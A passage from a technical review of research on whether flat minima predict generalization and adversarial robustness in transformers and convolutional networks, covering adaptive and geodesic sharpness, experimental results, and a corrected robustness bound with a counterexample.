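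Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues (2023), in *A Modern Look at the Relationship between Sharpness and Generalization*, tested whether this measure predicts how well transformers generalize. They also measured it after rescaling the class scores to a standard size, which removes the effect of confidence. They compared only networks with the same architecture and training data, because changing either changes the loss surface. ViT-B/16 and ResNet-152 have different architectures, so by that standard, comparing them provides little evidence about whether flatter networks generalize better.

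| Transformers | Number of models | Relation between adaptive sharpness and test error |
|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/16 trained on ImageNet | 56 | None, or sharper models did better |
| CLIP fine-tuned on ImageNet | 72 | None on ImageNet; sharper models did better on sketches, artistic renditions and difficult photographs |
| BERT fine-tuned on sentence pairs (MNLI) | 50 | Correlation of at most 0.04 |

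The BERT models differed only in their random seeds. They had similar accuracy on ordinary test sentences, but their error on one set of sentences designed to expose superficial strategies ranged from 45% to 95%. Sharpness did not predict which models would fail.

The learning rate probably explains the CLIP results. Higher learning rates led to flatter solutions but changed more of what CLIP had learned from a much larger dataset, so the models did worse on unfamiliar kinds of images.

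To check whether incomplete training was responsible, Andriushchenko and colleagues also trained 200 ResNets and 200 ViTs on CIFAR-10 and kept those with at most 1% training error. Among ResNets trained with the same data augmentation, flatter models did better, but this did not hold across all ResNets. Among ViTs, sharpness and test error had no strong positive relation even when the augmentation was the same, and some models whose sharpness differed tenfold had the same test error. The relation was even less clear on corrupted images, where a link between flatness and robustness should have appeared.

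A simple model shows why no single measure of sharpness can work for all data. In a linear model that represents each coefficient as a product of two weights, a suitable average-case adaptive sharpness equals the sum of the absolute coefficients, and the worst-case version equals the largest absolute coefficient. The solution with coefficients $(1,0,0,0)$ is therefore flatter than the one with $(0.5,0.5,0.5,0.5)$ by the average-case measure (1 against 2), but sharper by the worst-case measure (1 against 0.5). Which solution generalizes better depends on whether the true rule uses few inputs or many.

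Adaptive sharpness accounts for only some of a transformer's symmetries. In *Hide & Seek* (2025), da Silva, Dangel and Oore argued that the symmetries of attention hide the relation between sharpness and generalization. Their geodesic sharpness treats equivalent weights as the same point and measures how much the loss can change within a given distance in the resulting curved space. Approximating paths in this space to first order gives the existing adaptive measures. They report that, with higher-order terms, geodesic sharpness correlates strongly with generalization for transformers on image and text classification.

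This result suggests that the weak correlations for adaptive sharpness came at least partly from the measure. It doesn't show that reducing geodesic sharpness would improve generalization, or that transformers with low geodesic sharpness have low sensitivity.

Even if symmetries were handled correctly, flatness would not guarantee good generalization in every setting. *Flat Minima and Generalization* (2025) constructs smooth convex problems in which flat minima generalize poorly and sharp ones generalize perfectly.

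Interventions on flatness have the same measurement problem. In 2025 Ting Han and colleagues tested whether flatness causes generalization by using an estimate of last-layer flatness as a regularizer during grokking. Opazo showed that such a regularizer can change two networks' predictions in different ways even if both start out computing the same function. In longer CIFAR-10 experiments, Opazo found that regularizing this estimate could strongly but reversibly suppress generalization. The evidence that it specifically delayed generalization after the network had memorized the training data was less consistent.

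### Flatness and adversarial robustness

*Relating Adversarially Robust Generalization to Flat Minima* (2021) found that among networks trained on adversarial inputs, the more robust ones lay in flatter minima. The paper measured the flatness of the loss on adversarial inputs, so the result does not show that flatness of the loss on unmodified inputs gives robustness.

Walter, Adilova and colleagues (2025), in *When Flatness Does (Not) Guarantee Adversarial Robustness*, attempted to derive robustness from ordinary flatness. They split a classifier into features $\varphi(x)$ and a final weight matrix $w$. An attack on the input changes the features, and because the last layer is linear, an equivalent change of $w$ has the same effect on the output. They measured sharpness by $\kappa$, the squared size of $w$ times the total curvature of the loss in $w$. For an input change of size at most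 $\delta$, their bound on the increase in loss is

$$\frac{\delta^2L^2}{2r^2}\,\kappa+\frac{\delta^3}{24r^3}\,k\,m\,L^6 .$$

Here $L$ limits how fast the features change with the input, $r$ is the smallest length of a feature vector, $m$ is the number of features and $k$ the number of classes. The bound applies when the network is at a minimum of the loss.

Opazo found a counterexample to this bound. At a minimum, the average gradient over the training set is zero, but individual examples can have nonzero gradients that cancel. In the counterexample, three training examples have the same input, $x=1$, but two are labelled 1 and one is labelled 0. The best possible classifier gives label 1 a probability of ⅔, so no example has zero gradient. Moving the input to 0.99 raises the loss for label 1 by 0.00232, over 210 times the 0.000011 that the bound allows.

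The bound needs an additional term for the slope of the loss. If $h$ is the feature vector, $g_h$ the gradient of the loss with respect to it, and $D$ the largest distance between the weight vectors of two classes, Opazo proves that

$$\ell(h+d)-\ell(h)\le\|g_h\|\,\|d\|+\frac{D^2}{8}\|d\|^2$$

for any change $d$ in the features. This holds without assuming a minimum, and adding the same vector to every class's weights does not affect it.

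The missing slope term is also large in trained networks. Opazo shifted the features of 2,048 test images in five ResNets in the direction that raises the loss fastest. For shifts of up to 0.3% of the feature vector's length, the loss always rose by more than the curvature term alone allowed. At a shift of 0.1%, the slope term was typically about ten times as large as the curvature term.

Walter and colleagues found that flatness gives only limited protection. They made convolutional networks flatter or sharper by multiplying the final weights by factors between 0.25 and 50. In the flattest networks, the loss stayed almost constant at first as an attack moved away from the original image, but then rose abruptly. Multiplying the weights this way scales all the class scores by the same factor, which does not change which score is highest. A given attacked image therefore gets the same label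 whether the network is flat or sharp, and flatness only makes the approaching error harder to detect from the loss.

Adversarial examples can lie in very flat regions. Walter and colleagues found that as an attack moved an image towards the wrong class, sharpness rose, peaked near the boundary between the classes, and then fell almost to zero. By then the network was confident in the wrong class, and high confidence flattens the loss whether or not the answer is correct. They call this flat region the "Uncanny Valley".

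Their experiments covered ResNets, DenseNet and VGG. They also argue that in networks with rectified linear units, the curvature of all earlier layers comes from the last one. They note that this fails for transformers, because attention adds its own curvature.

Opazo's corrected bound applies to the final features of any network with a softmax classifier, including a transformer. Dividing the safe distance by $L$ turns the bound into a guarantee about inputs. In a transformer, layer normalization can make $L$ so large that a general worst-case guarantee would cover only tiny changes to the input.
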